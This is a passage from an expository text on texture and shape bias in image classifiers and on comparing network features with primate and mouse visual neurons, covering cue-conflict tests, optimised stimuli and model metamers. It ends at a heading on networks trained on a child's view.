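The bias can be changed without stylised images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of it to the routine use of random crops in training, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. Such a crop can remove most of a dog's outline but leave plenty of fur. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy by about six percentage points.

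They then combined several simple alterations to the training photographs. The table shows the share of cue-conflict images that received each label, the resulting shape bias, and ImageNet accuracy.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape label | Texture label | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
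| Also with crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also with more frequent alterations and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 22.4% to 30.5% over the same series, so the change also helped with images not made by style transfer.

The training objective had a smaller effect. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%. But a network trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%, which suggests that the alterations mattered more than the objective. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that imitating how human eyesight develops raised shape bias from 34% to 85%. Imitating only the development of contrast sensitivity gave 73%, and imitating only that of visual sharpness gave 41%.

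Networks that tend to label images by texture still carry information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of ordinary ImageNet networks shown cue-conflict images. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers identified the shape more accurately than the texture (77.9% against 65.6%). In ResNet-50 they identified the texture better, but still got the shape right 66.2% of the time. Shape became harder to recover in the last layers.

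### Two networks with the same ratio

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out a problem with the score itself. Suppose one network gives the shape label to 8 of 100 cue-conflict images and the texture label to 2. Another gives the shape label to 80 and the texture label to 20. Their shape biases are

$$\frac{8}{8+2}=\frac{80}{80+20}=0.8.$$

The scores are identical, although the first network gave neither label to 90 of the images. Shape bias can also rise without a network getting better at recognising shapes. If the first network gave the same eight shape answers but only one texture answer instead of two, its score would rise to 8/9, or 89%.

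Something like this happened with one of the networks that Hermann and colleagues tested. A ResNet-50 trained to detect how far a photograph had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for one trained on labels. Its score was higher because it gave the texture label much less often (29.8% against 48.2%), while it gave the shape label only slightly more often (14.2% against 13.5%). By contrast, the alterations in the table more than tripled the share of shape labels, so they did make the network respond more to shape.

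Limiting the answers to 16 categories also affects the results. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, but rabbits aren't on the list, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet CNNs gave the shape label to 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture label to 21% when every category was available. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the share of shape labels among answers that match either cue rises from 16% to 40%, so the short list seems to understate the texture bias.

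### What people can see in the images

The human side of the comparison has a more serious problem, which is that people often fail to identify the texture in cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these images. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time, but the texture only 42%. Agreement among them (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

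Someone who recognises a cat but can't identify the texture will choose "cat", even if they would have chosen the texture had both been clear. The 95.9% shape bias therefore partly measures how recognisable the shapes were. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

Style transfer also fails to separate shape from texture. For example, a texture made from bottles includes bottle outlines. Kim and colleagues found that the categories networks recognised best from the content of cue-conflict images matched reasonably well with those they recognised best from outlines, but poorly with those they recognised best from silhouettes. The content therefore appears to carry local contours better than overall form. Recognition of the texture also correlated with recognition of pure shape images, which suggests that the texture contained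 some shape information.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that style transfer covers the background with texture as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence from the whole image receives more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. Participants also saw silhouette icons on their screen, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. Both flaws would exaggerate the gap between networks and people.

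### Removing one cue at a time

A network might follow texture when shape and texture conflict, yet depend mostly on shape when they agree, as they do in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues tested this by weakening one cue and measuring how much accuracy fell. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, while a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Twenty people took the same test, choosing each category from written names instead of icons.

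The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training closed much of the gap between ResNet-50 and people without changing the network's architecture. The gap also depends on the scoring method, since they counted a network's answer only if its probability was above 0.5. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the basic ResNet-50's score on images with disrupted local shape rose to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose to 75%, about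 the same as people's.

The comparison between 80% and 28% is not decisive, because the two alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left 52% of the texture, whereas the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger smoothing filter might have reduced accuracy much further. They acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges.

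Texture also matters more when the categories are more alike. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the categories, but the loss of more than a third of the accuracy after smoothing suggests that texture matters too. ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite images relied even more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

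Some of the disagreement is about how to define shape and texture. In a VGG-sized image, each piece of the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so the shuffle can split a cat's ear or eye. Burgert and colleagues count this as damage to local shape. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as any pattern with the same statistics throughout, which can include small shapes such as single bottles. Under either definition, the basic ResNet-50 did fairly well with pieces 75 pixels wide and badly with pieces 37 pixels wide. It seems to need structures larger than the grain of fur but smaller than a whole animal.

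### Showing the cues separately

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture in separate images. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten recognised mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images are white contours on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. People agreed much more about these images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

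The scoring uses the network's full ranking of categories. If the correct label has rank $r_i$ for image $i$, then

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

Three images whose correct labels rank first, second and fourth give a score of $(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14)/3$, or about 0.58. Each network gets separate scores for shape and texture, so a network that is weak on both no longer looks the same as one that is strong on both.

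A ResNet-50's texture preference (texture's share of the two scores) was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Adversarial training greatly increased shape preference on the cue-conflict images but had no significant effect on this test.

These results don't replace the older ones, because they don't measure whether the network favours shape or texture when the two conflict in the same picture. A preference of 0.49 may partly reflect how easy the selected hourglasses and strawberries are to recognise, and the researchers chose the categories to be recognisable to both people and networks. They validated the benchmark largely by checking that training methods had the effects they expected, which is weak support if those expectations are in dispute.

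### Texture as VGG defines it

Using cue-conflict images to test whether VGG relies on texture is also partly circular, because style transfer defines texture by the Gram matrices of VGG-19's activations. An image has "elephant texture" if its Gram matrices match those of elephant skin, regardless of what a person sees in it.

To see why, imagine a network whose label depends only on its Gram matrices $G$, so that its label for an image $x$ is $h(G(x))$. Style transfer with texture picture $t$ makes $G(x)$ close to $G(t)$. Then

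$$h(G(x))\approx h(G(t)),$$

and the network will tend to give $x$ the same label as the texture picture, however clear the cat's outline is. The real VGG may not be very different, since its Gram matrices alone are almost enough to label ImageNet photographs. The same match means less for human vision, because Gram matrices only partly capture how people sort textures, as de Paolis and colleagues found.

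The circularity is only partial. Style transfer also matches VGG's activations for the content photograph, so VGG could have relied on those instead of the texture. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were not used to make the images, but they had a texture bias too. The most useful check is a control experiment without style transfer, in which Geirhos and colleagues filled one object's silhouette with another object's texture. People again favoured shape, and the networks' texture bias was weaker than on the stylised images. Some texture bias therefore exists without style transfer, but its size depends on how the images are made.

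The 81% shape bias after stylised training is open to a similar objection. Training on Stylized-ImageNet teaches a network to ignore whatever style transfer changes, and the cue-conflict test then measures how well it does so. Geirhos and colleagues used different style transfer methods for the training and test images, partly for this reason, but both match statistics of VGG's channels. The network could have learned to ignore these changes without learning to use an object's overall shape.

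### Sensitivity to arrangement

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested this possibility with an odd-one-out task. Each trial contained a photograph and two textures synthesised from its Gram matrices, which had similar local patterns in a scrambled layout. A network's choice was the image whose final-layer activations were least like those of the other two. Guessing would find the photograph a third of the time. People found it 85.5% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 69.4% of the time. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, which had looked the most human on the cue-conflict test, found it only 52.6% of the time, so it was worse than the ordinary network at detecting that an object's layout had changed.

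This test also depends on VGG's Gram matrices, and a network might find the photograph by detecting flaws in the synthesised images. A transformer trained to fill in missing patches scored 93.7%, higher than people did, but this could be due to detecting such flaws as easily as to sensitivity to shape.

The same result appears in a test that doesn't use Gram matrices. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to make sets of 16 square patches that can be arranged to form either of two objects, such as a wolf or an elephant. A network gets credit only if it labels both objects correctly, so it can't succeed by recognising the patches alone. Stylised and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on this score. Across 86 networks, the two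 measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

The networks that came close to human performance on the anagrams were transformers trained either without labels or on captioned images. Of two transformers of similar size, both with about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the one trained on labels scored 24% on the anagrams and the one trained on captions scored 78%.

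### What remains of the texture-bias claim

The best-supported conclusion is that older networks with standard ImageNet training depend on smaller parts of a picture than people do. The cue-conflict images, shuffled photographs and odd-one-out task all provide evidence for this, and they have different flaws. The broader claim that CNNs prefer texture to shape has much weaker support, because the result changes with the categories, images and scoring.

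The claim that convolution causes the bias is weaker still, since the same ResNet-50 architecture can have a shape bias of 20% or 80%. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) nevertheless describes texture bias as inherent to convolutional networks. Its results also show that texture bias can be useful. A network with more widely spaced filters had a stronger shape bias and was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches, but it was 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds. The texture of fur can help a network trained on ImageNet to distinguish the dataset's 120 dog breeds.

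Researchers still use cue-conflict tests, increasingly alongside others. *The Shape of Events* (2026) combines the original 16-category test with shuffled patches, and *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) adds images in which one cue is weaker. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) extends the idea to seven kinds of conflict in vision-language models.

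Style transfer is a good way to find images on which networks and people disagree. These disagreements are informative even when we don't know exactly how much shape or texture an image contains. Measuring a network's reliance on either cue requires knowing those amounts, so style transfer is poorly suited to it. A network with a shape bias of 40% doesn't necessarily use shape twice as much as one with 20%, and it may not use shape more at all.

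## Comparisons with human and animal vision

A network could agree with people on every label and still represent pictures differently, so a closer comparison has to look inside both the network and the brain. In monkeys and people, visual signals reach the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex, and pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where some neurons respond strongly to faces or other objects. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* summarises evidence that lower network layers tend to predict activity in earlier areas, and higher layers activity in later ones. This similarity is real but loose, since any system that builds complex features from simple ones might have it.

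Synthesised images allow stricter tests. If a network's features match those of a neuron, an image optimised through the network should excite the neuron. If a network discards the same information as people do, people should see images that produce the same response in the network as the same kind of thing. Images optimised through networks excite neurons fairly well, but networks discard very different information from people.

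### Optimising an image for a neuron

Nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron's response. The usual solution is to fit a model to the neuron and optimise the image through the model. In its simplest form, the predicted response is

$$\hat r(x)=\sum_k w_k\,a_k(x),$$

where the $a_k$ are activations in one layer of a network, and the researcher picks the weights $w_k$ that best reproduce the neuron's recorded responses. Maximising $\hat r$ is then the same as visualising a direction in the network, except that the recordings determine the direction.

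In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used this approach in area V4 of macaque monkeys. The synthesised images pushed activity at the targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels. Bashivan and colleagues also tried to control many V4 sites independently, and describe the results as unprecedented but not yet perfect.

*How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, reports that the features came from AlexNet. The original study is therefore the most direct evidence in this group that features learned by labelling photographs resemble those of the brain. The resemblance needn't hold unit by unit, because the fitted model can combine many of AlexNet's activations to match the responses at one recording site.

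The term "naturally occurring" could also mislead, because the naturalistic images in the dataset were 640 grey pictures of computer-rendered objects, such as chairs and planes, pasted onto unrelated photographs. An image that excites a V4 site more than any of these might still excite it no more than something a monkey sees in a normal day.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker and Sinz led a similar study of V1 in five mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse about 5,000 photographs and recorded from more than 2,000 neurons. Overnight, they trained a small convolutional network to predict the responses, then used it to make an optimal image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. Over the following days, they showed these images to the same neurons.

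Many of the images optimised for V1 neurons had sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, whereas the textbook view is that a V1 neuron responds best to an edge or a set of stripes at one orientation. Researchers usually model this preferred pattern as a Gabor patch, which is a few stripes that fade out at the sides. The table compares the neurons' responses to the optimised images and to other images.

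| Compared with | Neurons | Optimised image gave more | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image from a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural patch | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Whole photograph containing that patch | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The optimised images excited some neurons more than natural patches did, but for 87 of the 150 neurons the difference was not significant in either direction. The network had picked the best patch from only 5,000 new photographs, and a larger search would probably have found patches that excited the neurons more. The chosen patches already looked very similar to the optimised images, so the odd shapes that excite these neurons seem to be common in natural scenes.

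The network in this study learned from neural responses, not category labels. Its success shows that optimising images through an accurate model works on a real brain, but doesn't show that image classifiers have the same features as mouse V1. Walker and Sinz chose neurons with reliable responses that their models predicted reasonably well, so the results may not hold for neurons that are harder to model.

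### A search guided by firing rates

Another approach needs no model of the neuron. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture. They began with 40 codes for random grey textures and showed a monkey each picture for a tenth of a second while recording from a neuron in IT. They kept the ten codes whose pictures evoked the most firing and produced 30 new ones by recombining and randomly altering the successful codes. They repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours.

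The method was first tested on CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, where the results could be compared with those for over 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Most of the evolved images activated their units more than any of the photographs did. For the "honeycomb" unit, the evolved image produced about 1.4 times the activation of the best photograph.

They ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, recording from single neurons or small groups of neurons in the brain. Responses to the evolved synthetic images changed significantly in 45 experiments, almost always increasing, while responses to a fixed set of reference pictures stayed level or fell slightly. The strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. In Evans's terms, these evolved images are superstimuli for living neurons. In the other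 21 experiments, it is unclear which kind of image produced the stronger response.

Some of the evolved images were partly recognisable, while others resembled no familiar object. The images for one neuron repeatedly showed a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots, and the natural images that excited it most included the heads and torsos of monkeys. An image evolved for a site in another monkey looked somewhat like a person in a protective mask and gown. The natural images that excited this site most showed an animal-care worker who visited daily in that clothing, which suggests that the monkey's experience had shaped the site's responses.

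The pictures also predicted, to some extent, how neurons would respond to photographs. The researchers compared the final image for a neuron with a large collection of photographs, using activations in one of AlexNet's late layers to measure similarity. The neuron responded most to the nearest photographs, less to those at a middle distance and least to the farthest. This is a fairly easy test. The nearest photographs to a face-like image are mostly faces and the farthest are mostly places and objects with straight edges, so a neuron that responds to anything with a face would pass.

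The generator acts as a regulariser because it limits the search to images it can produce. Its features came from a classifier, CaffeNet. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a later study with the same generator, explains that its designers trained it to turn activations from a late layer of that network back into images. The generator can produce an enormous range of contours, spots and textures that match no particular object, so the neuron's responses can still steer the search towards many kinds of image.

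Running the search with two different generators helps separate the neuron's contribution from the generator's. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* does this in V1, V4 and posterior IT, using the same neuron's firing to guide both searches in one session. A feature that appears with both generators is less likely to be an artefact of either.

The success of Ponce and colleagues' search is weaker evidence for classifier features than Bashivan and colleagues' result, because the search selected pictures using the neuron's own responses. In some cases, the evolved images excited neurons more than images optimised through network models of those neurons. The models were evidently good enough to find strong stimuli, but they did not fully capture what the neurons respond to.

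*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* targets activity in whole regions of the human brain. The method first finds the ImageNet categories that a model of the brain predicts will produce the desired response, then refines the image within those categories. A strong response may therefore depend a good deal on the choice of category, for example when the image used for a region that responds to faces is a face.

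### Different images, nearly the same response

We might want to know both which image excites a neuron most and which changes to that image leave the response almost as strong. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a neuron's selectivity (the features that evoke its strongest responses) from its invariance (the variations that preserve a strong response).

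Researchers used Walker and Sinz's method to make 20 more images for each mouse V1 neuron, as different from one another as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of the maximum. When they tested the images on 500 neurons in eight mice, the average response was about 75% of the response to the single best image. This was a little below the prediction but still very high, since only 0.17% of 41 million natural patches exceeded 64% of the maximum in the model.

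Some neurons responded to almost any crop from a particular texture. Many had a two-part receptive field, in which one part responded to any crop of a texture and the other only to a fixed pattern. A single optimal image couldn't have revealed this, because it would have contained one crop of the texture with no sign that others would work equally well. Feature visualisation has the same limitation in networks.

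Weak responses may have their own structure. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes images that minimise and images that maximise the predicted responses of macaque V1 and V4 neurons. It focuses on neurons that respond in a graded way to most pictures.

How invariant a neuron seems also depends on the images used to test it. Ponce and colleagues showed IT neurons three natural and three evolved images at several positions, sizes and rotations. The order of a neuron's responses to the natural images stayed fairly stable under these changes, but the order of its responses to the evolved images did not. A neuron might therefore seem less invariant when tested with images that excite it strongly than with images that excite it only moderately.

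Two images that excite one neuron equally can still look different to the animal, because other neurons respond to the difference. Ding and colleagues tested this by recording from many mouse V1 neurons at once while showing pairs of images made for the same neuron. A simple classifier used this activity to identify which image the mouse had seen, with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Finding out what an entire stage of processing ignores therefore requires images that match across all of its responses at once.

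### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Colour vision provides the classic example of such a match. The human eye measures colour with three types of sensor, so two lights with very different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if each type responds equally to both. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers, and experiments with them helped establish that the eye has three types of colour sensor.

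Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. They recorded all the activations $f(x_0)$ that a photograph $x_0$ produced at one stage, started a new image $x$ from noise and adjusted its pixels to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert f(x_0)\rVert}.$$

This is essentially the feature inversion of Mahendran and Vedaldi, deliberately without the regulariser.

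Every later stage takes its input from the matched one, so two images whose activations match at that stage also match at all later stages, and the network gives them the same label. The researchers accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and if their activations matched far better than those of two random photographs would.

Every image classifier must have metamers. VGG, for example, reduces the 150,528 numbers in an image to 1,000 scores, so around any image there are at least 149,528 independent directions in which a very small change leaves all the scores unchanged, to a first approximation. People also discard much of what reaches their eyes, so the experiment tests whether the network discards information that people need.

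Participants clicked on one of 16 category icons, as in the cue-conflict experiment, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Feather and colleagues asked for a category rather than whether the metamer looked identical to the photograph. They reasoned that a network trained only to label objects need not preserve every visible detail, and that it should pass the test if people still see the same kind of object.

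Twenty-two people tried to recognise metamers from five standard ImageNet networks, and another 21 did the same for five networks trained on larger datasets. For all ten networks, people recognised metamers from early stages well, did worse with later ones and were close to chance at the last stages. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no detectable pattern. The networks still labelled these metamers correctly, as the method requires. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave the same result, with late metamers that sounded like noise.

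A single image that matches a photograph throughout a stage but looks like noise is enough to show that the stage has discarded something people rely on. This holds even though some metamers are always recognisable, since every photograph is a metamer of itself.

Failed optimisation doesn't seem to explain why people couldn't recognise some metamers. The correlation between matched activations was typically close to 1, and small differences in how well they matched didn't predict which metamers people recognised. Training on category labels isn't the cause either, since networks trained without labels gave similar results.

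Texture bias does not explain why networks' metamers are unrecognisable to people either. Two networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet had metamers just as unrecognisable as those of ordinary networks. Such training can therefore make a network look much more human on cue-conflict images without changing which image differences its late stages discard. This is another reason to doubt that shape bias measures how similar a network is to people.

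### What makes metamers easier to recognise

Metamers from all five adversarially trained networks in the main tests were significantly more recognisable than those from standard networks. Training on random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. Engstrom and colleagues had already published images suggesting that adversarial training helps, and Feather and colleagues measured the effect with participants. The late-stage metamers still weren't fully recognisable, and the test probably makes them seem clearer than they are, because participants chose from 16 icons and even a badly distorted image can be enough to rule out most of them.

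A smoothness penalty also helped people recognise the metamers of a standard AlexNet, though less than adversarial training did. This measurement confirms that inverted images are recognisable partly because of the penalty.

Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between a network's robustness to adversarial changes and the recognisability of its metamers was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant. Something else about the training seems to affect how recognisable the metamers are.

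Results from two altered versions of AlexNet support the same point. One smoothed its grids before shrinking them, a standard engineering fix that prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other began with fixed filters modelled on V1 and had noise added to them during training. Both were about equally robust, but the version with smoothing had much more recognisable metamers, which is a bit surprising given that the other copied part of the brain. The improvement was mostly at the intermediate stages, with little change at the end.

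Training on far more images didn't solve the problem. Networks with larger training sets tend to perform better on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as line drawings and silhouettes, but across 26 networks this ability did not correlate significantly with metamer recognisability. A network can get better at labelling drawings while its late stages still produce equivalent responses to a drawing and a patch of noise.

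### Other networks fail too

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on all the other networks. Metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50 were generally unrecognisable to the other networks as well as to people. Across 219 stages of different networks, the metamers that other networks labelled correctly were largely the ones that people recognised.

Many of a network's invariances are not shared by other networks, even those trained on the same photographs, so the mismatch is not simply between people and machines. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for other networks to label, which suggests that such training removes some of these network-specific invariances.

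This may also help explain why White's prints worked on classifiers that hadn't guided the drawings. An image that exploited what one of the six guiding networks ignores would have scored badly with the other five.

Each human brain may have peculiarities of its own, as each network does. Nobody can make the equivalent images for one person and show them to another, because that would require measuring all the activity in the first person's visual system and optimising an image to match it. If brains do have such peculiarities, the experiment found a general property of recognition systems rather than a difference between networks and people.

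Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the peculiarities, so a recognition system doesn't need them. Brains could therefore lack them, though this doesn't show that they do. The experiment still rules out these networks as full models of human object recognition, because people couldn't recognise images that the networks represent in the same way as photographs.

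Passing the test would prove much less, because a system that copied its input would have perfect metamers and recognise nothing. Failing it shows only that the network's features aren't enough to account for recognition, and the brain may still have those features.

### How a good model of a neuron can have bad metamers

Brain-Score is a set of tests that rate how well networks match brains and behaviour. Its neural tests cover V1, V2, V4 and IT, and mostly work like the model-fitting step in Bashivan and colleagues' study. A program fits weights that predict a neuron's responses to some images from a network's activations, then measures how much of the variation in the neuron's responses to other images the fitted model explains.

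The five networks in Feather and colleagues' first metamer test ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on such a neural benchmark at the time, so the leading models of the visual brain had metamers that people couldn't recognise. Feather and colleagues also compared the neural scores of 26 networks with how recognisable their metamers were at the same stages. The correlations for V4 and IT were modest, and none remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The neural scores were fairly similar across networks, which would make any correlation harder to detect, but also means that the benchmark barely distinguished networks whose metamers differed a lot.

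A model can predict a neuron perfectly, yield images that excite it beyond its natural range and still have bad metamers. Suppose, for example, that an image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the neuron's response is $n=x_1$. In photographs, $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 0.5 and $x_2$ is always 0. A network unit that computes $v=x_1+x_2$ would predict the neuron perfectly on photographs, because $v=n$ whenever $x_2=0$.

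Among images of length at most 1, $(0.71, 0.71)$ maximises $v$, and the neuron responds to it more strongly than to any photograph. But the neuron doesn't respond at all to the image $(0, 0.5)$, even though that image gives the unit the same activation as the photograph $(0.5, 0)$.

| Image | Network unit | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest photograph, $(0.5, 0)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimised image, $(0.71, 0.71)$ | 1.41 | 0.71 |
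| Metamer of the photograph, $(0, 0.5)$ | 0.5 | 0 |

An image can excite the neuron by moving only partly in the right direction. Half of the change in the optimised image is along $x_2$, which doesn't affect the neuron, but the other half is enough for a record response. To share the neuron's invariance, the unit would have to respond to exactly what the neuron responds to. Photographs can't reveal the unit's mistaken response to $x_2$, because $x_2$ is always zero in them, but optimisation from noise reveals it quickly because $x_2$ is free to vary.

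In the example, the model also predicts a response of 1.41, but the neuron's actual response is 0.71. Checking the size of the response is therefore a stricter test than checking whether the synthetic image produces a larger response than the natural ones. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* uses Bashivan and colleagues' synthetic images in this way, to test whether models fitted to ordinary images still predict V4 activity on unusual ones.

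With real recordings, the fit can also leave out activations that don't help predict the neurons, so a network could score well even if most of its activations have no counterpart in the brain. Metamers have to match all the activations, so they also depend on the ones the fit leaves out.

### Brain-Score and human texture categories

Texture is another case where a high score doesn't carry over. De Paolis and colleagues' comparison of Gram matrices with human texture labels, discussed earlier, used 5,640 texture images in 47 categories, such as "striped", "scaly" and "blotchy". For each layer they examined in 12 networks, a program sorted the images into 47 groups by the similarity of their Gram matrices. The researchers then measured how much an image's group reveals about its human label.

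Identifying one of 47 equally common categories takes $\log_2 47$, or about 5.5 bits. The best layers provided at most about 2.7 bits, which is roughly equivalent to narrowing the options from 47 to seven. Deeper layers usually did better than early ones.

The shortfall may make the networks look worse than they are. The people who labelled the images could give a texture more than one description, and a surface can reasonably be both blotchy and stained, so another person might not reach 5.5 bits either. The sorting program also did not use the labels, so a classifier trained on the same Gram matrices might find information that the grouping missed.

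Networks with higher Brain-Scores were no better at this. The correlation was −0.13 for the overall score and ranged from −0.26 to −0.06 for the four brain areas, and none of these was close to significant. With only 12 networks, though, a correlation would have to be about 0.58 to reach significance, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. All 12 were also convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

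De Paolis and colleagues conclude that texture perception involves mechanisms that networks trained to recognise objects don't capture. This is plausible, but a network might also represent textures much as people do, in ways that its Gram matrices don't preserve. Brain-Score evaluates a network's activations, while the texture test evaluates Gram matrices, a summary of those activations that discards position.

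### Starting from what people can see

Metamer experiments usually test whether images that a network represents alike also look alike to people. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) instead started with people, using a program that changes a photograph until a participant can just tell it from the original. This locates the edge of the set of images that look the same to that person.

Trying every possible change would take forever, so a network supplies the directions. They chose an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because earlier work had found that its metamers were closest to human ones. They computed Gram matrices for 1,000 ImageNet photographs at an early, a middle and a late layer, then used a statistical method to find separate components along which the matrices vary. They kept three components per layer and explored each in both directions, which gives 18 kinds of change.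 If $y_0$ lists the photograph's values on the components, the program looks for an image with

$$y=y_0+t\,e_p,$$

where $e_p$ picks out one component and $t$ is the size of the change.

On each trial, participants saw the original and the altered image in random order, followed by a copy of one of them, and said which one it matched. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second. The program used their answers to choose the next value of $t$ and made the new image during the experiment.

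People were less sensitive to changes in the early layer's statistics than to changes in the late layer's. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its later processing. This seems to contradict Feather and colleagues, who found that metamers from early stages were the most recognisable and those from late stages the least.

The two results can both be right, because they concern opposite kinds of error. Feather and colleagues looked for differences that people notice but the network discards. An early stage discards very little, so its metamers look almost like the original photograph. Kamao and colleagues measured how large a difference in the network has to be before people notice it. Because an early stage discards so little, it also registers many differences too subtle for people to see. Late stages discard much more, including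 information that people use.

However, the comparison between layers depends on how one measures the size of a change. Kamao and colleagues scaled each component by how much it varies across photographs, so a change of one unit is equally unusual in every layer, but not necessarily equally large in the picture. People may notice late-layer changes sooner because they alter the pixels more visibly, rather than because late layers are more like human vision.

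## Photographs and networks as stand-ins for visual experience

Researchers who use an image classifier to study human vision usually substitute a collection of photographs for years of visual experience. Some have also used pictures made by classifiers as a substitute for hallucinations. Networks can also learn useful features from a child's view of the world, so using photographs to study recognition is less of a problem than it seems. It is harder to learn about hallucinations from classifier-made pictures, because a picture can resemble a hallucination without having the same cause.

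### What a photograph collection leaves out

People see a continuous, moving scene with two eyes and choose where to look. A photograph, as Evans points out, is still and rectangular. The photographer has also framed the subject for other viewers, which makes it easier to find than an object in a cluttered room.

ImageNet's labels omit much of what a scene means to the person looking at it. Evans gives the examples of feeling fear when a German shepherd runs at us and inferring sadness when we see someone crying. ImageNet has a label for the German shepherd but none for running, fear or sadness.

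ImageNet spreads its photographs fairly evenly over its categories, whereas a child sees a few things again and again. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) sorted annotated video from a toddler's head camera and dropped the labels "mom" and "book" to balance their test, because both filled so many frames. An infant might also see the same cup from hundreds of angles, while ImageNet would include hundreds of cups but show each only once. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) studies such repeated views of individual objects using mealtime recordings from infants' head cameras.

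### Networks trained on a child's view

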